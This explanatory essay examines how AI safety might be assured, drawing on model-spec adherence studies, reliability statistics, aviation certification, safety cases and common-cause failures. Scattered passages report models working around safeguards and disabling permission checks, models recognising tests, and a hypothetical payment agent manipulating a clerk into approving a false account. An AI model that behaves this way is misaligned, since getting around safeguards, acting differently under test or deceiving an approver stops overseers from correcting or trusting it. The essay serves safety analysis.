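OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for its Claude models. Chan's essay for the research organisation GovAI, *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, identifies no other developer that had clearly published such a document. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and the company's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) emphasises that the document explains the reasons for its guidance. *Model Integrity and Character*, a commentary, gives the constitution's length as 84 pages and contrasts the document with the long list of binary rules in OpenAI's Model Spec.

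That contrast is now less sharp. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style guidance (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). It still sets firm safety boundaries, but both companies now rely heavily on the spirit of their documents, which is quite different from the error tolerances Achiam had in mind.

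The drawback is that outsiders can't always tell what a model is supposed to do. Before Anthropic's current constitution came out, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) criticised the company for leaving the intended behaviour open when values conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

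Detailed principles can conflict too. In 2025 a team that included Anthropic researchers generated more than 300,000 queries that brought principles in model specs into conflict, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities. These are failures of validation, because no amount of training can make a model satisfy two contradictory instructions.

STPA offers another way to write such documents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) derives 29 principles for an AI tool and the software around it from an analysis of the tool's hazards. Each principle therefore has a stated reason and a particular place in the software where it is enforced. But the tool does only one job, and a chatbot would have far more hazards.

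### How well models follow the documents

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, tested the company's models with 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each conversation came with a note on what compliance would mean, and another AI model graded the replies. GPT-4o, released in 2024, complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations were simple and everyday, and did not test how models behave as agents or with users who try to trick them.

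Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, put models under more pressure, with four tests for each rule that ranged from a plain request to an attempt to push the model into a violation. On rules that the documents state strictly, with words such as "must", Claude Haiku 4.5 violated Anthropic's rules in 0 of 88 tests and a Claude Sonnet model did so in 3 of 87. GPT-4o violated OpenAI's rules in 58 of 160. On a smaller set of tests, GPT-4o violated them 41.5% of the time and the newer GPT-5.5 31.7%.

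Part of the difference between the companies comes from the documents. The two Claude models violated the Model Spec's strict rules about 19% of the time, and every model did better overall on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's. The rates also depend on which AI model does the grading. Rhodes and Singer had two other models regrade some of the answers, with these violation rates for each company's own strict rules:

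| Model tested | Anthropic grader | Google grader | OpenAI grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The tests probably also make models look somewhat worse than they are, because passages tended to lose their qualifications when they were turned into testable rules. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules that they could test only by asking for prohibited content, and they expect models to obey those rules most reliably.

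OpenAI's 87% and the 31.7% violation rate for GPT-5.5 are compatible. The first figure comes from ordinary conversations about the whole document, while the second comes from tests of strict rules, and half of those tests were adversarial. Chan warns that even accurate percentages are hard to interpret, because a low score may only mean that a rule is hard to teach. Pressure to score well could also tempt developers to write vaguer rules.

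Neither set of tests covers the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints, but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Inside the company, monitors caught it working around safeguards, or starting other agents with permission checks turned off, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they examined, a figure that excludes anything they missed. At a rate of 0.01%, a model that produced a million outputs a day would do this 100 times a day.

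### From chatbots to an AI founder

Achiam was right that people can write down much of what a present-day model should do, and developers can get models to follow most of it in ordinary use. Another reader, who broadly agreed with Byrnes's essay, observed that much of the safety work on systems like ChatGPT is writing an ever larger specification. But engineers would not accept a sensor that failed its strictest requirements in a third of tests. Chan suggests that developers state the level of adherence they aim for, which would bring their documents closer to specifying the error tolerances Achiam wanted.

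These results are much weaker evidence about superhuman AI. In OpenAI's tests, people could check the note describing a compliant answer because they knew what such an answer looked like. Nobody could write that note for a business strategy no human has thought of. Prohibitions are easier to check, because a court can decide whether a company broke competition law without knowing how to run the company. But the court has to find out what the company did, which would be hard if an AI kept the accounts, wrote the contracts and acted faster than anyone could read.

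A model that obeys in tests may also fail to obey in new situations, a problem known as distribution shift. In a mild example, GPT-4o's compliance score was 21 percentage points lower on adversarial requests than on plain ones, while the scores of the two Claude models hardly changed. No test has shown how a model behaves when it has a real opportunity to take power.

STPA relies less on an AI's good intentions. The payment program's limits hold whatever the agent is trying to do, as long as the agent can act only through the program. Mylius's diagram has at least 24 instructions, and asking four questions about each makes at least 96, which is manageable. But an AI founder would keep finding new ways to act, and each would raise questions that no analyst had asked. Its owner could forbid everything outside the diagram, but that would make the founder less inventive. Byrnes expects enormous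 commercial pressure to build AI founders without such restrictions.

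## Can safety be shown before a system is used?

After a company writes down what its payment agent must never do, it still has to show that the agent will comply, preferably before giving it access to a bank account. The obvious way is to test the agent many times and count the failures. This works well when occasional failures are acceptable, but it takes an impractical number of tests when failures must be very rare.

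### Counting hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, whatever happened on earlier uses. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. To find out how small, take the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

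(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. At any higher rate, a run of n tests would include a failure at least 95% of the time. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the failure rate. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

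An agent that makes 3,000 test payments without a mistake probably goes wrong less than once in 1,000 payments. It might still go wrong once in 2,000, and a bank that used it for a million payments a day would have about 500 mistakes a day.

The rule works for hours of operation too:

| Claim to be shown | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
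| Less than one failure in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| Less than one in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| Less than one in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| Less than one in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The last row is aviation's target for each catastrophic failure condition. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates test times for a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single unit would take 1.14 million years on average to fail for the first time, and 10,000 units tested together would take 114 years to produce a first failure. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten units because such systems are so expensive.

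Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because common faults show up first and removing one of the rare ones that remain changes little. Butler and Finelli looked at a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a command and control system whose expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold when testers ran it for about twelve times as long.

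Littlewood and Strigini also work out what a clean record implies about the future. For someone who starts with no opinion about a system, the chance that it runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, a 10% chance of running another 9,000, and about a 0.1% chance of running another million. Anyone who expects it to run for a million hours without failing must have other reasons for trusting it, and the test adds very little to those reasons.

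One advantage for AI developers is that software is easy to copy. A million copies of an agent could together run for three billion hours in about four months. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they thought the main doubts would then be whether the simulation is realistic and whether testers can trust the method that marks each result right or wrong.

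Testing for the worst outcomes in real trials would risk causing them. NASA's 1-in-270 limit for a crewed launch would be very loose for a risk to everyone. Showing that an AI meets even that limit would take about 810 trials without a failure, and nobody can give an AI 810 real opportunities to take over.

### How aircraft get approved anyway

Aviation regulators accept calculation in place of three billion hours of testing. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a column in a computing magazine, recounts how this came about for fly-by-wire controls, in which computers connect the pilot to the control surfaces. In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration first wanted the computers to be as reliable as the wings, which meant never failing, but engineers could not design to that requirement. In May 1974 the agency sent NASA a memo that asked for the one-in-a-billion figure instead and let manufacturers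 show they had met it "by analysis".

Safety estimates based on the failure rates of parts work well for parts that fail at random, but less well for design mistakes, which are in every copy from the first day. Boeing estimated that a battery on its 787 would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice within two weeks in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. That was at least 200 times the predicted rate, and regulators grounded the fleet.

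Software doesn't wear out, so regulators control how people write it. Developers have to test every requirement and check that the tests exercise the whole program, and the rules are stricter where a failure would do more harm. The rules set no numerical limit on software errors, because the committee that wrote them concluded that no available method could show that a program met one. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that a very low failure rate is necessary but that "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They later acknowledged that some people considered this interpretation a caricature.

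Bloomfield and Rushby, who have both spent decades assessing critical systems, write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that no accident to a modern aircraft has happened because its software departed from its safety requirements. They blame software-related accidents on the requirements themselves. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor. The program did what its designers had asked for, but false readings from that sensor led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

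Manufacturers also test whole structures. In 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 until one broke, just short of the required 1.5 times the greatest expected load, and then reinforced the design. Engineers can learn a lot from one such test, because a new wing that holds a large load will also hold every smaller one. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails on particular combinations of events that nobody would pick out beforehand, so a program that handles inputs of 1,000 and 1,002 can still fail on 1,001.

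Even a full-scale test covers only what its designers thought of. Engine makers fire dead birds into running engines, but the geese that stopped both engines of an airliner leaving New York in January 2009 weighed about twice as much as the largest bird in the test. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues list other hazards that engineers understood only after something had gone wrong in service, including hail in jet engines, volcanic ash, and ice that forms in fuel within a certain range of temperatures. They argue that hazard analysis depends on what the analysts already know. For example, asking what would happen if fuel leaked near a hot duct helps only if the analyst knows that fuel can catch fire.

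### What stable designs contribute

The sociologist John Downer concludes from cases like these that tests and calculations can't explain why airliners are so reliable. In *Rational Accidents*, he argues that such reliability should be impossible to reach, since even the most careful assessment can contain undetectable errors. In an article, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he reasons that an engineer who promises one failure in 10,000 hours has to anticipate whatever might happen once in that time. Each further factor of ten, which Downer calls a step in the "march of nines", means anticipating events ten times rarer. Long before the promise reaches one failure in a billion hours, he argues, something important will have escaped every test and model.

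Yet the critical systems of airliners do seem to fail less than once in a billion hours. Downer argues that this is because engineers calculated and tested what they could, then spent decades studying failures to learn what they had missed. Those lessons applied to the next aircraft only because it closely resembled the last one. Manufacturers therefore delayed or gave up new materials and layouts that looked better on paper. Regulators could encourage this restraint but not fully enforce it, because nobody can define exactly what counts as a small change to a design.

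Some arithmetic supports Downer. At 40 million flights a year, averaging two hours each, the world's airliners need nearly 40 years to fly three billion hours. No single model flies enough to show that it meets the target, so the evidence has to combine the records of many models, which makes sense only if the models are alike.

Fly-by-wire is only an apparent counterexample. It was a large change, and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* credits it with more than 25 years of service without causing a death, but it was first tried without passengers. NASA flew a fighter with digital controls in 1972, sixteen years before the first airliner that depended on them entered service. McCormick and colleagues recommend the same approach for other new technology, such as testing a pilotless crop sprayer over a field that nobody may enter.

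Downer thinks aviation's practices transfer poorly to other technologies, and AI seems a clear case because developers replace their models every few months. But AI gains service experience very quickly. A chatbot with 100 million users who each spend ten minutes a day on it reaches three billion hours in about six months. Most of those hours, however, don't test anything dangerous. Every hour of flying tests the flight controls, but helping with homework reveals little about what the same model would do with the passwords to a power station.

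A new AI system can be safe even if no one can prove it. But Downer's argument is a reason to disbelieve anyone who claims to have shown that a new model is as reliable as an aircraft. It is also a reason to keep the same model in service for longer and to give it dangerous work only in small steps.

### An argument that a payment agent is safe

When testing alone can't settle whether a system is safe, engineers often write a safety case, which argues from evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear engineers formally introduced the method in 1965.

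Take the agent that pays a company's suppliers, and suppose the company claims that it will never send money to an account that a clerk has not approved. The argument is that the agent can send money only through a separate payment program, that the program refuses any account missing from an approved list, and that only the clerk can change the list. If all of this is true, the claim follows whatever the agent tries to do. Each part needs its own evidence, and a good safety case also records the doubts:

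| Part of the argument | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can send money only through the program | The bank's record of who may give it instructions | A file that the agent can read might contain the clerk's banking password |
| The program refuses accounts missing from the list | 30,000 test payments to such accounts, all refused, and an outside review of the code | The tests might have left out foreign account numbers |
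| Only the clerk can change the list | The program's access settings | The agent might send the clerk a convincing request to add a false account |

By the rule of three, the 30,000 refusals mean the program probably lets through fewer than one such payment in 10,000. But no number of test payments can resolve the last doubt, because the weak point there is the clerk. The company could have the clerk phone each new supplier on a number that the agent didn't provide.

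Bloomfield and Rushby call such doubts "defeaters". In the method they recommend, the writers must either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The writers should also judge separately how rarely the system will fail and how confident anyone can be of that. Someone might be 95% confident that an agent makes fewer than one bad payment in 10,000, which still leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the claim is wrong.

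A safety case can also become paperwork that confirms what everyone already believes. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod, but an official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. Downer's point about stable designs applies here too. The air force had altered the aircraft several times during those years, notably so that it could refuel in flight, so part of its record came from earlier versions.

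### What assurance specialists think is missing

AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute have taken up safety cases since 2024. Specialists from older industries mainly criticize how much of the system these safety cases cover and when developers start making them.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who call themselves outsiders to AI, think developers focus too much on the model and too little on everything around it. Like Khlaaf and West, they want safety judged for particular uses. A general-purpose model has no single use, so they suggest working through some representative ones in detail. They found that most safety frameworks from companies and governments relied on weak evidence, such as red-teaming, and on adjusting the model when it misbehaved. They compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". They would prefer a separate program, simple and thoroughly checked, that watches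 the model and can stop it. Operators of a nuclear reactor can similarly keep it within safe limits by watching a few temperatures, pressures and flows, without following every atom.

Bloomfield and Rushby are right about the payment agent, because a simple guard can check an account number. But a guard for an agent that writes software would have to recognise harmful code, which is almost as hard as writing good code. Developers often have another AI model do the checking, and that model then needs its own safety case.

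Feakins and colleagues, at the University of York, think that AI developers start their safety cases too late. In established industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is scrapped. AI safety cases are mostly arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries, and that this justification fails if the researchers leave out the methods behind that success.

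Their example starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe. It covers two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and requires evidence from development, release and later use. To reduce the first danger, a developer could filter weapons information out of the training data, train the model to refuse requests for it, and add safeguards for what gets through. A named person would have to accept the remaining risk.

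This is more thorough than a test before release, and the failure at OpenAI supports it. The model's safeguards failed during a training run, before a release-day safety case would have begun. But the example is a sketch, and it gives no method for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that an operator may stop reducing it when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. They suggest the rule partly to address the problem that human extinction might count as an infinite harm. It doesn't obviously help there, because avoiding an infinite harm would be worth any cost.

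Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for AI more generally. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence of risk. The Nimrod is a good example of what Greenblatt fears. Bloomfield and Rushby share the worry about bias and propose countering it with counter-cases, which argue that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are more sceptical of a similar idea, the "risk case", because the British defence ministry considered it and rejected it.

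AI developers are borrowing safety cases from other industries. The method has a good reputation, but there are few measurements of how well it works. It would help to know how often systems with good safety cases turn out to be unsafe. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was little hard evidence of how well recommended safety practices work, even in industries that had used them for decades.

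### Models that recognise a test

All these methods use test results as evidence, and a result is useful only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. In 2015 US regulators announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this. Researchers in West Virginia had found the excess emissions by measuring the exhaust while the cars were driven on the road.

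Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute describes an alignment test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such a test.

The rule of three shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them. If suspicion doesn't change its behaviour, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%. If suspicion makes it behave better, only the other 120 tests count, and the failure rate is probably below about 2.5%. Even that is optimistic, because the model may have recognised some of the 120 as tests without showing it.

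The 96% figure does not show that suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour, or that the model can tell a test from real work. If it suspected a test just as often in real use, it might behave equally well there. To find out, researchers would have to measure how often it suspects a test during ordinary work and whether its behaviour changes when it does.

Test awareness mainly makes good results less trustworthy. Misbehaviour in a test still counts as misbehaviour, and a model that breaks into a practice network has the skill to do so. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, since a model that suspects a test might hold back. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real tasks. They can also watch models in actual use, as the researchers did with the Volkswagens, although by then the models may already have caused harm.

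Tests of separate safeguards depend least on whether the agent believes the situation is real. The payment program, for example, refuses an unapproved account whatever the agent believes about the payment. But a clever agent could hide a weakness it had found in the program, so testers should also attack the program themselves.

### Models that nobody fully understands

Nobody can calculate an AI model's behaviour from the numbers inside it, so developers don't know how it will behave in situations that fall between the ones they have tested. They also have little basis for judging whether a new model is similar enough to the last one for old results to apply. Bloomfield and Rushby say this forces assessors to treat the model as a black box and rely on methods that give "very low confidence".

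Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside models. In December 2026 Anthropic's team moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* explains that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. For now, a safety case can use them only as supporting evidence.

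People rely on some things they don't understand. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it worked until the 1970s. Regulators approve drugs largely on the results of trials. A trial with 3,000 patients can rule out only side effects that strike more than about one person in 1,000, so doctors keep reporting problems after a drug goes on sale. An AI system could earn a similarly modest amount of trust without anyone understanding it.

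Unlike a drug, an AI model may recognise when it is being tested. This problem and researchers' limited understanding of models are worse together than either would be alone. Long testing could partly make up for the limited understanding if models behaved the same way in tests as in use. Test awareness would matter much less if researchers understood models well enough to see what they would do when they did not suspect a test.

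Some safety arguments avoid both problems. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the fear that a nuclear power station might explode like a bomb. An engineer could try to calculate how unlikely that is, but it is more convincing to point out that the core does not contain enough of the right material. Similarly, a model on a computer with no network connection can't send anything over the internet, whatever its goals. Such arguments become harder to make as developers give models more to do.

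British nuclear inspectors limited how far analysts could rely on software that the inspectors could not fully assess. As Littlewood and Strigini describe, their guidance told analysts never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in every 10,000 times it is needed, however good it seems. If a plant needs to be safer than that, other protection has to make up the difference. An AI regulator could similarly limit how much credit a developer gets for a model's own good behaviour. With a limit of one failure in 1,000, an agent that had 10,000 chances a year to do serious damage would be assumed to take ten of them, and the developer would have to show that other safeguards could stop all ten.

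## Do backup safeguards fail independently?

A developer that can't prove its model safe can put other safeguards around it. A filter might screen users' requests, a second model might watch what the agent does, and a person might approve anything risky. The protection this adds depends on whether the safeguards fail at different times. Engineers have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, because backups have often failed together.

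### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose an aircraft has three control channels, any one of which is enough to fly it, and each fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three on the same flight is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a bug in software they share. The aircraft then loses all its channels on 0.05 × 0.001 of its flights, or 5 in 100,000. That is 50,000 times as often as the first calculation suggested, although each channel on its own is exactly as reliable as before.

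K. N. Fleming introduced this correction in 1975, and it is perhaps the most common one across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of university lectures. The beta factor, written β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause common to all the channels. (It has nothing to do with the reliability index, which structural engineers also write as β.) If each of n channels fails with probability p, then

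chance that all fail ≈ ((1 − β) × p)ⁿ + β × p

For channels that each fail once in 1,000 flights, the formula gives these chances of losing all of them:

| Channels | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

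Once there are two channels, adding more achieves very little, and an engineer does better to look for ways to reduce β.

The hard part is estimating β. An international standard for electronic safety systems has a checklist of 37 questions for this, such as how far apart the channels are and how well the staff are trained. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the computers and between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that nobody has explained the scores. Researchers who reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas sites found higher values of β than many of the usual sources give.

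The nuclear industry has better data. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes 321 events at US reactors between 1995 and 2005 in which one cause affected several similar parts. Only 32 disabled the whole group. In groups of two, 25 of 80 events disabled both parts, but in groups of five or more, only 2 of 142 disabled every part. The beta factor assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group, so it overstates the risk of losing a whole large group.

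The reactor data suggest that about 0.6% of failure events in a group of three parts disable all three. If the aircraft's channels failed in the same way, it would lose all of them on about 1.7 flights in 100,000. This is a third of the first estimate but still about 17,000 times the figure for independent failures.

### One engine and three hydraulic systems

On 19 July 1989 United Airlines Flight 232 left Denver for Chicago with 296 people on board. The aircraft, a DC-10, used three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. It could fly safely after losing any one of them, but it had no manual backup because the surfaces were too heavy to move by hand.

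About an hour into the flight, a large metal disk in the tail engine burst. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, the US regulator's account of the accident, explains that the three systems ran close together in the cramped tail and that engine fragments damaged all three. The pilots could steer only by varying the power of the two wing engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft crashed on landing and 111 people died.

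The next day, an aviation safety specialist said that design engineers expected the loss of all three systems "something like once every 300 years" (Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying*). But in August 1985, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 had lost all four hydraulic systems when a bulkhead burst near the tail, and 520 people had died. The engineers' estimate may have been reasonable for systems that wear out separately, but two airliners had now lost all their hydraulic systems because of damage in one place.

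The inspections that should have caught the fault were not independent either. The disk had contained a flaw since its manufacture in 1971, and a crack had grown from it. United's mechanics inspected the disk six times, each time with a fluorescent dye that reveals cracks. At the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was probably about half an inch long, and investigators concluded that a proper inspection should have found it. Six inspections by the same method at the same company offer much less protection than six independent inspections would.

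The 185 survivors lived partly because the pilots could steer with the engines, which did not depend on hydraulics. This was a poor substitute for the normal controls, and investigators who tried it in a simulator concluded that nobody could have landed the aircraft safely that way. But it still worked after the burst because it shared almost nothing with the systems it replaced. The FAA later revised its guidance on protecting vital systems from engine fragments, and the manufacturer added a valve to keep the fluid in one hydraulic system if its lines in the tail broke.

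### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Physically separating backups, as with hydraulic lines, doesn't protect against software bugs, because every copy of a program has the same ones. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without talking to each other. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority result. This works best if the teams make different mistakes.

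*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

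Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed on the same test about twice, but they did so 325 times.

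The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, one part of the task was to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking the angle between them, but more than one student checked for an angle of zero and forgot that it might also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

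Supporters of the method objected, above all Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They called the student programmers' work a "casual programming process" and argued that rigorous development and more testing would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

Knight and Leveson write in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence at all. Their best evidence is a later NASA study in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method much closer to what Avizienis recommended. One of the critics took part, and the team again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

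A stronger objection is that a system that votes gives a wrong answer only if most of its versions are wrong in the same way. If they merely disagree, it can detect that something has gone wrong. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that gives no answer has also failed, but that depends on what the system is for. Two programs controlled railway signals around Gothenburg in Sweden, and whenever they disagreed the signals turned red. The trains stopped, which was inconvenient but safe. A program that has to intercept a missile can't safely do nothing. Many AI agents can stop safely, as the trains did. For example, an agent that pays suppliers can usually wait for a clerk to step in.

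Voting also helped in the original experiment, and Knight and Leveson never claimed that the method was useless. Groups of three programs failed about 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold, so anyone who assumed independence would have badly overestimated the system's reliability.

### When the safeguard causes the accident

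The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that an extra safeguard can do harm, not just achieve little. He wrote about systems that are both complex, so that their parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. He thought serious accidents in such systems were inevitable, and that each new safeguard made the systems more complex.

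His main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. When the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, three backup pumps started as intended, but someone had left the valves between them and the steam generators shut. Elsewhere, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

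At Three Mile Island the backups failed to help, but at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit a safeguard started the accident. Late in the project, its designers had added metal plates at the bottom of the reactor vessel in case fuel ever melted. In October 1966 a piece came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Perrow's worry matters when adding a safeguard would cause more accidents than it prevents. Suppose a dangerous event occurs once a year, each safeguard independently fails to stop it one time in ten, and each safeguard also has a 0.2% chance a year of causing an accident itself. With one safeguard, the yearly risk is about 10.2%. It falls to 1.4% with two and 0.7% with three, but rises to 0.81% with four, because the fourth causes more accidents than it prevents. These numbers are invented, but for any safeguard that can cause accidents, there is some point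 beyond which adding another copy increases the risk. Perrow's argument therefore supports limiting the number of safeguards and keeping them simple, but not eliminating them.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This looked like a hard case for a theory that predicts accidents, because no weapon had ever exploded by accident, but Sagan found a long list of near misses. In January 1968, for example, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near an American base at Thule in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the base's early-warning radar so that, if contact was lost, commanders could tell a broken radio link from a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the base or one of its bombs had exploded, the bomber, which was meant as a backup, would itself have made it look as if an attack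 had begun.

Sagan later added that people may check less carefully when they know others are checking too, and that organisations may use extra safety as a reason to take more risk. The space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals at each joint. Managers kept launching after hot gas had damaged some of the first seals, partly because they trusted the second. In January 1986 cold weather stiffened both seals in one joint, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart with seven people aboard.

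Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked instead why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company that ran a nuclear plant, and called them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, several people watch each landing, and anyone who sees a problem, however junior, can stop the landing. A seaman on the Carl Vinson once reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the seaman the next day.

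These cases show that overlapping checks by people can work well for years, but it is less clear that they refute Perrow. Leveson and colleagues later pointed out that carriers and air traffic control are less tightly coupled than they look, since an aircraft can usually circle or land elsewhere while people sort out a problem. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute because it doesn't say how often accidents should happen, so people can credit a good record to the organisation or to luck.

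The two sides do agree that having time to respond is valuable. The officers on the Carl Vinson could act on the seaman's report because the aircraft could land elsewhere. An AI agent that finishes a task in seconds gives its overseers no time to respond unless its developer builds in a delay, for example by holding large payments for a day.

### Models that share blind spots

Many of the safeguards around an AI model are AI models themselves. A developer may use one to filter requests, another to monitor an agent and a third to review the agent's code, and may build all three from the same model as the agent. Rausand and Lundteigen list shared features that let one cause disable several parts, including design, software, staff and procedures. AI safeguards built this way would share most of these features.

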